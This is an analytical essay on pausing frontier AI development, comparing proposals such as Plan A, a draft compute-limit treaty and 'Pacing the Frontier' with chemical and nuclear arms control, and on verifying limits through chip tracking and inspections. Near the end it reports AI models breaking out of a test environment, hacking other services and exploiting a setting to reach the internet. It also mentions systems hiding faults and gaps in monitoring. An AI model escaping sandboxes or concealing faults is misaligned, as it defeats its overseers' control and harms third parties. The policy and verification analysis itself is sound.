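The last dispute over inspection ended in 1991, when the United States dropped its demand for access anywhere at any time and accepted "managed access", which lets a government shield unrelated secrets from inspectors. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it the following January.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
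|---|---|---|
| Declarations | None in the treaty; voluntary reports later | Weapons, weapons plants and relevant industry |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and others on demand |
| Destruction | Each state destroys its own stocks unsupervised | Inspectors watch, with a ten-year target |

Chemical plants also have civilian uses, and a factory that makes insecticide could make nerve agent. But a French study put the smallest militarily significant stockpile at 1,000 tons, and using it also takes special equipment and trained troops, which are difficult to hide. Governments tested inspections at private chemical plants from 1989, and the industry supported a ban, so by 1992 negotiators had practical experience of what inspectors could check without exposing trade secrets.

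The convention entered into force in April 1997 and originally set a 2007 deadline for destroying declared weapons. By April 2001 Russia had not destroyed any of its stockpile, according to Leitenberg. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023.

The inspections have not prevented every violation. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after that. They attributed the first of these attacks within about three years, whereas the Soviet and then the Russian government took 13 years to admit that the anthrax in Sverdlovsk had come from a military site.

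## Artificial intelligence: the proposed orders of pause and agreement

A few private companies, most of them American, develop the most capable AI models. To stop that work, a government would have to restrain its own companies and confirm that a rival government was restraining its companies too. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and company employees have proposed several ways of combining a pause with an agreement, and they disagree about which should come first.

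### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to begin immediately, last at least six months, include all the key companies and be open to outside verification. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules and work with politicians on regulation. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause.

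More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No major company paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. In 1921, Senator Borah had also asked for a six-month pause to gain time for study and a possible agreement, and Congress had refused.

Even if the companies had agreed, the pause might not have slowed development much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could have spent the six months buying chips and preparing its next model.

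In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement, which more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The statement called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely. Because nobody has superintelligence yet, the ban avoids the old objection that a freeze would leave one country with a technology that another lacks. A ban on testing missiles with several warheads would have had the same advantage before August 1968. However, a missile test is a distinct event, while nobody knows at what point in training a very capable model would become superintelligent.

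### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads this small research group, which is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in disaster. Its members think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a story about what governments should do, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement.

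The group mainly wants to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China.

| Time in the story | What the governments do | What happens to AI development |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Agree a first deal and declare where their AI chips are | New training runs stop for a while |
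| Early 2030s | Send inspectors to each other's data centres and set a shared ceiling on capability | Training resumes, and both countries raise the ceiling together |
| Around 2035 | Hold the ceiling at the level of top human experts | More capable models are on hold, but existing ones stay in use |
| About 2040 | Let development restart once they are confident that the AI systems are safe | Work on superintelligence begins |

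Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why chips come first. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. All research and training in those centres would be public, so each country could see what the other was building.

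Some summaries leave out the first halt. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause that gives the industry time to prepare for safe development. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a crude, rushed stopgap deal that the governments later develop into a lasting system. Plan A therefore has two freezes, with a rising limit between them. The United States and China reach the first deal before any freeze is in force, while their companies are still racing. They then negotiate the permanent rules while training is halted, much as Iran and the six powers negotiated under their interim deal.

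### Why Plan A restarts development

If the two governments can stop all training in 2029, they could simply stay stopped. Alexander gives four reasons why they should not:

- Agreements break down. He cites New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the 2015 deal with Iran.
- A government might hide some chips. The plan assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of them, and that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.
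- Chips and training methods keep improving. Once a university laboratory could train a dangerous model, nobody could verify a pause.
- Advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics.

The first reason is weaker than his examples suggest. The holiday in battleship building lasted about fifteen years, and most nuclear powers have gone about thirty years without a test. Still, the leading nuclear powers had little to gain from new tests, whereas a country that restarted AI development might gain a great deal. The third reason seems strongest to me because it would apply even if both governments kept their word.

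The plan would pause AI development at the level of top human experts because systems at that level might still be similar enough to today's for existing safety methods to work. If those methods failed, guarded data centres might still contain these systems, but could not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, people would use the systems to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the pause could continue indefinitely if they had not solved alignment by 2040.

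He and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they did, he sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about part of the order. In the story, almost nothing important happens until the United States has a deal with China. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this, because Congress could probably pass serious domestic rules more easily than the president could reach a deal. He also thinks China would be more likely to join a system that the United States already had in place.

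His argument depends partly on his belief that Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, so that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. If he is wrong, China could use the time to catch up. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet programme.

### Stopping sooner, or slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other choices a president might face. Under Plan D, American companies develop AI at full speed. Under Plan C, they slow down a little for safety, but by less than their lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. Plan B adds action to slow China down, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops AI development almost completely under an international deal.

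Plan C is close to a one-sided moratorium, and the American lead determines its length. A few months might be enough to fix a known fault in a model, but Kokotajlo doubts they would be enough to solve alignment, partly because a capable system could hide its faults until it was too late to fix them.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers Plan S. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects that people who rely on AI for help with alignment will reach wrong answers and continue anyway. But he thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to stop. A separate draft treaty would also halt dangerous development, partly by setting thresholds for training compute.

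The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously but thinks such a deal would be unstable. In its version of the plan, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* objects that a taboo would not be enough. Governments would need intrusive surveillance, and disputes between them over which research was legitimate would be far more common than they are for cloning.

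Proposals also differ on what to freeze. Plan A restrains new training methods while the number of chips keeps growing. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while letting companies improve their software slowly. He argues that a larger stock of chips would make any later race faster.

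### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories.

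The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause, but governments could then slow development if they ever needed to. The signatories' main reason was that no company or country can slow the field on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

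This puts the means of verification before any commitment to stop. It responds to the main weakness of the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify but had no system for verifying it. It is also much easier for a company to endorse, since building the tools doesn't require it to stop anything. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked another company, but it did not make the pause conditional on its rivals' actions.

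The monitoring tools may come too late, as a ban on testing missiles with several warheads would have after 1970. If companies automate AI research before governments can monitor them, the easiest moment to stop may have passed. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028, which leaves little time to develop the tools and negotiate their use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more definite sequence in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, then the companies would coordinate on how fast to advance, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

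Because a company can invite evaluators into its own offices, Amodei's first step avoids the kind of dispute that divided the powers in 1955 over when inspectors should arrive and what they could see. But evaluators at two American companies cannot tell China what the American government is doing, or the United States what Chinese laboratories are doing. A pause between the two countries would need both to grant access.

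### What the governments have done

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology industry, and they issued no joint statement. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, has described Chinese suspicion of the American approach. That November Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not limit the development of AI.

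After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

The governments did not announce negotiations on a freeze or on limits to AI development. An incident channel could help one government warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control, and officials who use it might learn to trust one another a little more. But the channel does not oblige anyone to stop training a model or to observe a limit on AI development.

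### Objections in the United States and China

American opponents of a pause fear that China would cheat. If the United States slowed down and China continued in secret, China might gain a decisive military advantage. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention makes this fear reasonable. Plan A assumes that both sides will cheat as much as they can, and designs the inspections accordingly. This helps only if the inspections work against a determined government, and nobody has yet tried them.

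Another fear is that even an honest agreement would cost the United States its lead. Davidson's article gives the division of computing power in the Plan A story:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The American advantage over China would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. China would also get American training methods, since all research would be public. Davidson worries that if the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed, which he thinks could end in a worldwide dictatorship. He still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound, because he expects it to reduce the danger of losing control of AI by more than it increases the danger of dictatorship.

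China has the opposite problem with a simple freeze. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its better models and ten times China's computing power. The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze when it was behind and accepted one after it had caught up. A Chinese official could reasonably see an American offer to freeze as the Soviets did when they were behind.

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because China is losing the race and would benefit from a deal that turned it into a tie. But Davidson fears the terms that make the plan attractive to China. An unequal agreement is possible, since Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 in return for limits on American and British bases. The United States might offer China access to chips or AI services instead of equality, though China would have to believe that the offer would last.

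Some American policy specialists want the United States to extend its AI lead over China before bargaining. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes faster work on verification, but also a longer lead, to buy time for managing risks and to increase "US leverage in international negotiations". Reagan used a similar argument for new missiles and binary chemical weapons. With AI, a larger lead might give China more reason to want a deal, but it would also make a freeze at existing levels less acceptable to it and give American companies more to lose.

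Some Chinese specialists hold instead that the two countries need a shared vocabulary for AI risks before they can agree on *red lines*, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do. This could be a way to delay, but the lack of shared definitions is also a practical problem. Negotiators in 1921 disagreed about whether a single battleship was finished, and "superintelligence" is much harder to define.

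Even with a shared ceiling, countries would still have many quantities to negotiate. Plan A includes a cap on industrial robots, partly to keep a country from rebuilding its chip factories too quickly if the agreement broke down. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that there is no obvious way to divide the cap. The United States would object to a cap based on existing robot numbers because China has more, and per-person limits would reduce China's lead. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The review suggests leaving robots out of the first deal.

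Many sceptics reject the reason for a pause. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the whole scenario implausible because he does not think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, since it would impose heavy burdens to prevent something they do not think will happen.

This disagreement also affects the bargaining. Kokotajlo argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is dangerous to the country that owns it, and he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. If American leaders believed this, they would see a pause as a way to protect themselves and would care less about losing a lead they could not safely use. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because he thought they had little military value. Leaders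 who see AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power will judge a pause by how it affects their position relative to the other country, as their predecessors did with missiles.

### The positions by order

| Order | Who proposes it for AI |
|---|---|
| Freeze before talks begin | The signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted companies to stop at once and write the rules during the pause |
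| Freeze as the first agreed step | Supporters of Plan S and of the draft treaty; the AI Futures Project, for the first halt in Plan A |
| Limits while development continues | The AI Futures Project, for the early 2030s; Kokotajlo, in his later preference for American rules first; Amodei, if companies agree on a pace |
| Reductions first, freeze afterwards | None of these groups |

The 2025 statement on superintelligence could fit either of the first two rows, depending on whether governments negotiated the ban or declared it separately. "Pacing the Frontier" fits none of them, because its signatories want the tools for an agreement before anyone decides whether to freeze or limit AI. Plans B, C and D do not involve an agreement with China.

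None of the proposals in the table begins by cutting existing AI capabilities. Unlike a navy that scraps a battleship, a company that deletes a model can keep a copy, and people who rely on the model would object to losing it.

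## Monitoring a limit on AI training

If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development tomorrow, then within days or weeks each could locate the other's largest data centres, and inspectors could confirm that the chips inside had no power. Neither government could yet confirm that a working data centre was only running existing models and not training a new one. Most proposals for a pause depend on that check because they would allow people to keep using existing models, but it would take years to prepare.

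### Why the plans start with chips

A developer needs training data, algorithms and computing power to make a more capable model. People can copy and hide data and algorithms, but computing power comes from chips that inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, using a machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but a country would find it hard to build a new one in secret.

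A large data centre is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, the draft's unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them draw about 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines and substations that supply such a site, and can detect its waste heat.

Chips are harder to define than battleships, however, because no clear line separates AI chips from other kinds. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as AI chips. The same chips can also either train a new model or answer questions with an existing one, which engineers call *inference*. A data centre is about as easy to watch from the outside as a shipyard, but the work inside is as hard to identify as the work in a laboratory.

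### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Soares does, and their draft would halt dangerous AI development for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforced these rules:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
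| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would have to be at the site. The developer would submit its code, give the inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only training methods on an approved list.

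The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. People could keep using all of them, so the draft sets a limit below the existing level without requiring any reduction. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty as a precedent for such a low ceiling, but that treaty required navies to scrap ships.

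The separate limit of 10²³ covers *post-training*, the further training a model gets after its main run. Companies have released many large models for anyone to download, and no government can recall the copies. The limit would at least stop people from improving them much.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A developer can calculate the compute in advance, so the draft agreement uses a compute threshold as a proxy for capability, much as SALT used launchers as a proxy for warheads. Better algorithms could get more capability out of 10²⁴ FLOP, just as MIRVs put more warheads on each launcher, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training.

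Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The choice of 16 makes sense in light of the thresholds. The length of a training run is

t = C / (n × p × u)

where *C* is the training compute, *n* the number of chips and *p* the peak speed of each. The last term, *u*, is the *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Assuming 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 chips reach the monitored threshold in about a week:

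10²² ÷ (16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, a hundred times as long as they would need to reach the lower threshold. Both times double if the training uses 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation. The owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the lower threshold, but passing the upper one would be impractical. Since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

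Companies can keep training above the thresholds until the treaty takes effect, when such training becomes illegal. The parties then have 120 days to register their chips. The freeze is therefore the first step under the agreement, and it comes before most of the checking.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower route, which they describe as hypothetical. The two governments would first exchange information about their data centres and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before bringing the treaty into force. Training would continue throughout the earlier stages.

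### What each side could find, and when

The draft's appendix estimates how quickly the authorities could find groups of chips (*clusters*) of different sizes. The times below again assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the authorities would have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
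| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

Most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centres, so the authorities would account for most of the world's computing power early on, even though finding most of the clusters would take much longer. The schedule assumes, however, that governments will already have been tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect.

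The authorities expect to find a cluster of 1,000 chips by day 10, only two days before it could finish a banned run. They allow the same ten days to find a cluster of 5,000 chips, which could finish the run in just over two days. A single banned run would probably do little harm, since companies have already trained many models above the threshold. A project that stayed hidden for years would be far more dangerous.

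The appendix also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives the parties 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. The appendix projects that registering the smallest of these will take until the second year. Either the deadline is too short or the parties would have to tolerate gaps in the first registers.

### From sales records to interviews

Monitoring would start with chip records. Chip designers and server makers know whom they sold to, so each government could compare several years of sales with what owners declare. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

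Records of past sales are far from complete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Taiwan is another complication, since it makes most of the chips but China does not recognise its government. The drafters suggest copying an existing arrangement, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

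The next layer is a register of declared sites. Each party would list the location, number and type of its chips and how they are connected, and update the list every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips but would move small clusters into shared buildings, where they could use them remotely as cloud customers do now. Satellite images could then help find large sites missing from the register. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and other plants that use a lot of electricity, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

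Inspectors could easily recognise a data centre from inside and count what was there. Under the draft agreement, they would be present continuously at declared sites. If they suspected an undeclared site, the country would have to let them in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every such visit would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. The draft would therefore let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors would still not know what was at the site.

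Inspections would also carry the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, that openness helps the other side. The danger is greater with AI than with missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model itself. Harack and colleagues add that a government can wipe a computer's memory but not a person's, and suggest that people who examine secret material might have to stay out of government and leading AI companies for some years afterwards.

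Records of a declared training run could show whether the developer described it accurately. Harack and colleagues divide these checks by timing. Before a run, the developer files a plan with its code, data and settings. During the run, the computers save a transcript that includes successive versions of the model. Afterwards, a checker can repeat parts of the run to see whether nearly the same model comes out. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and the match may not be exact because the hardware introduces small variations. Checking beforehand can prevent a forbidden run. Governments may find a check afterwards easier to accept, but it would come after the forbidden model had been trained.

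A simple hardware-based check is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so slow connections would let a data centre serve its users but make training impractical. This could be one of the quickest ways to keep existing models in use during a pause. However, Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers can train one model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, slow cables would give less protection.

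A more exact check would record what the chips do without revealing it. In one scheme, devices in the network turn the traffic into short codes that hide the data but would expose any change made to them afterwards. The operator later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, run the other government's secret tests, and release only the result. Some leading chips can already produce such codes through a feature called confidential computing. But the scheme depends on the neutral data centre, and nobody has publicly solved its security problems.

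Building new monitoring functions into the chips would be slower. Companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not easily rule out a hidden function. The new chips would then take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

Interviews and intelligence are the final layer of monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers. For research that needs few chips, people may be the only good source of information, as they were for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

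### How long it would take, and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. Governments could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that algorithms will improve quickly and that the checks must work even for military and intelligence agencies that use AI for secret purposes. Two governments that exempted such uses might be ready sooner, though each would have to worry about what the other was doing under the exemption.

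| Means of checking | Estimated preparation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding clusters above 10,000 H100s | Days, with earlier tracking | Scher and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Chip functions that resist tampering by a state | Two to five years | Scher and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| Full verification of rules on data-centre computation | About five years | Harack and colleagues |

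All of these estimates are from 2025 and assume a serious effort, which Harack and colleagues say first requires political will.

The cost is less certain. Harack and colleagues leave open how difficult, expensive and time-consuming it would be to deploy the network-device scheme at scale. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated that the burden of inspections alone, including interruptions to data centres, would be no greater than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The estimate holds only if the rules are confined to large-scale training in data centres and cannot be evaded with ordinary chips. It excludes the cost of making special hardware and any loss of computing speed.

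Nuclear verification also has an encouraging record. Baker looked at inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, checks on American and Soviet missiles, and the detection of nuclear tests. In each area, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. But these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and successful attempts might have gone undetected. Detection also does not guarantee compliance, as the United States found when it confronted Russia over its banned cruise missile.

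The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection, governments greatly strengthened the system. All the strongest systems in Baker's study had replaced weaker ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and giving its inspectors the legal authority to expand it later. He thinks it is also essential to prepare a secure and affordable way to inspect chips without exposing what is on them.

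Later work has changed the technical part of this advice. Baker considered building checks into the most advanced chips, for training that needs thousands of them. Two years later, Harack and colleagues thought that devices outside the chip could be ready much sooner. Scher and colleagues rely at first on inspectors at the site, and knew of no significant progress on secure chip functions since a 2024 study. Harack and colleagues also expect more sites, because they assume that small data centres will matter as well as large ones. If so, inspections could cost considerably more than Baker estimated.

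### What the checks would miss

Every layer except the last depends on finding or monitoring chips, so the largest gap is research into better algorithms. A few people with ordinary computers could work on new methods, and their work might look like permitted research. The draft would have researchers report accidental discoveries and would place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. This might deter people who want to obey the law, but would offer much less assurance that a government wasn't hiding a small team.

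Post-training is difficult to control for a similar reason. Small changes to a model take relatively little computing power, and Harack and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to govern them all once copies of the model have spread. The limit of 10²³ FLOP covers only large changes, and nobody knows how much capability a series of smaller ones could add.

Undeclared chips would remain a concern for years, since the smallest clusters are the hardest to find and smuggled chips may be missing from the sales records. The risk depends on how many chips are hidden and whether someone can use them together. A few scattered chips matter little as long as training an advanced model takes thousands.

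Finally, a model could be dangerous even if its developer obeyed every threshold. The coalition could test models after training and lower the thresholds at once if the results were alarming, but the tests might fail to detect a capability. Someone might also find a new way to get better results from an old model without training it further.

That last possibility raises the question of how to monitor inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up AI research very much, so they could concentrate on training, which is easier to check. As models improve, that assumption becomes less safe, and a pause might also have to restrict how people use existing models.

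### Freezing chips, training runs or capabilities

A government could freeze the number of chips, the training of new models, or model capabilities. The limits that are easier to monitor address the danger less directly.

| What the parties freeze | What the other side could see | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | New factories, sales and large data centres, mostly from outside | Developers could train better models on the chips they have |
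| Training runs | Whether large sites are switched off, from the start; what working chips are doing, after years of preparation | Algorithms, and small changes to existing models |
| Capabilities | Test results, once a model exists | Nothing in principle, but the tests may be wrong |

A freeze on chip stocks resembles the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Both governments could start checking it soon, which Davidson's proposal to stop building chip factories and data centres would require. The freeze would slow the growth of computing power but not pause AI development.

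A freeze on capabilities directly limits what people fear. Plan A's later ceiling, at the level of top human experts, is an example. But such a freeze requires the parties to agree on tests and trust the results. A developer also has to train a model before anyone can test it, which is too late if a single model might be too dangerous to create.

Harack and colleagues distinguish blunt controls on AI training, such as restricting how data centres may connect their chips, from finer ones that examine each computation. Blunt controls reveal few secrets but hamper harmless work, and the researchers conclude that they could probably slow the training of very large models without preventing it. A ban would require the finer controls, which are not ready.

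### A crude freeze now, or verification first?

The bluntest control is to turn the chips off. Under the draft, if inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must shut them down and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Governments could do this at the largest sites almost at once. But the same sites may be running models that businesses and the public use, and Harack and colleagues set the option aside because it would do so much damage to a country's AI industry. A pause that keeps all existing models in use would do much less damage, but for the first few years each side would have to take more of the other's compliance on trust.

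The case for acting early is that checking gets harder as more chips spread to more owners, and governments may start building secret data centres. Scher and colleagues also argue that the limit must take effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, monitoring training would not be enough. Governments would also have to control how people run the model, which needs more intrusive checks.

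A five-year programme may also take too long. If governments began one now, they would finish in 2031, about three years after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. People who expect slower progress have less reason to accept a crude freeze in the meantime.

The case for building verification first is that a freeze does not reveal cheating. The nuclear test halt of 1958 ended without an agreement on inspections, and an AI pause could fail in the same way, with each side suspecting the other of training in secret. A side that stopped while the other kept training would fall behind. Even unfounded suspicion might end the pause, which would make politicians less willing to try another.

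However, governments signed nuclear arms agreements before they could fully verify compliance, and improved the checks later. They could do the same with AI by treating data centres differently according to use. They could first shut down the clusters that train the most advanced models, while letting those that mainly serve users keep running with slower connections and inspectors on site. As better monitoring devices became available, governments could let more chips run. The costs would then fall mainly on the few companies training the most advanced models, and the pause would not depend entirely on trust.

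This would still leave a risk of secret training, particularly in smaller clusters, for at least the first two years. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how far a hidden project could get in that time. In 2026, a small project would probably have gained little, because it would have had to compete with companies whose public models were already far above the draft's threshold. A hidden project with tens of thousands of chips could gain much more, but satellites and sales records are also most likely to reveal a project of that size.

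Governments can do much of the preparation without a freeze. They can trace chip sales, exchange lists of data centres and test monitoring devices while their companies continue training. The draft's schedule for the first day of a halt assumes that governments have already begun this work.

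## How fast AI development could resume after a pause

After the Washington treaty, a navy needed about three years to replace a scrapped battleship. An AI company could restart training within days, because a pause would leave almost everything it needs in place. Inspectors can help other countries discover a restart sooner, but how long they then have to respond depends on how quickly the restarted programme reaches a level that matters to them.

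### What a pause leaves in place

A company that stops training still has its chips, which would probably run existing models until engineers switched them back to training. It also keeps its models' weights, so a new training run can start from its best model.

Most researchers would probably stay through a short pause, though some would leave during one that lasted years. Headcount at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), so a company that kept hiring could restart with more people than it had before. Researchers could also still collect data, design training methods and test ideas on small models during the pause.

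A country can acquire more chips and advance its research during a pause. After a year, its best model may be the same, but it may need less time to build a better one. Soviet engineers also prepared to resume testing during the nuclear test halt that ended in 1961, but AI research uses materials that are in everyday commercial use, unlike a nuclear test site.

### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, and used the time to improve isolation and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

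OpenAI's halt was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that when the company announced the halt on 18 August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

In September, OpenAI halted the training of its strongest models a second time, because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

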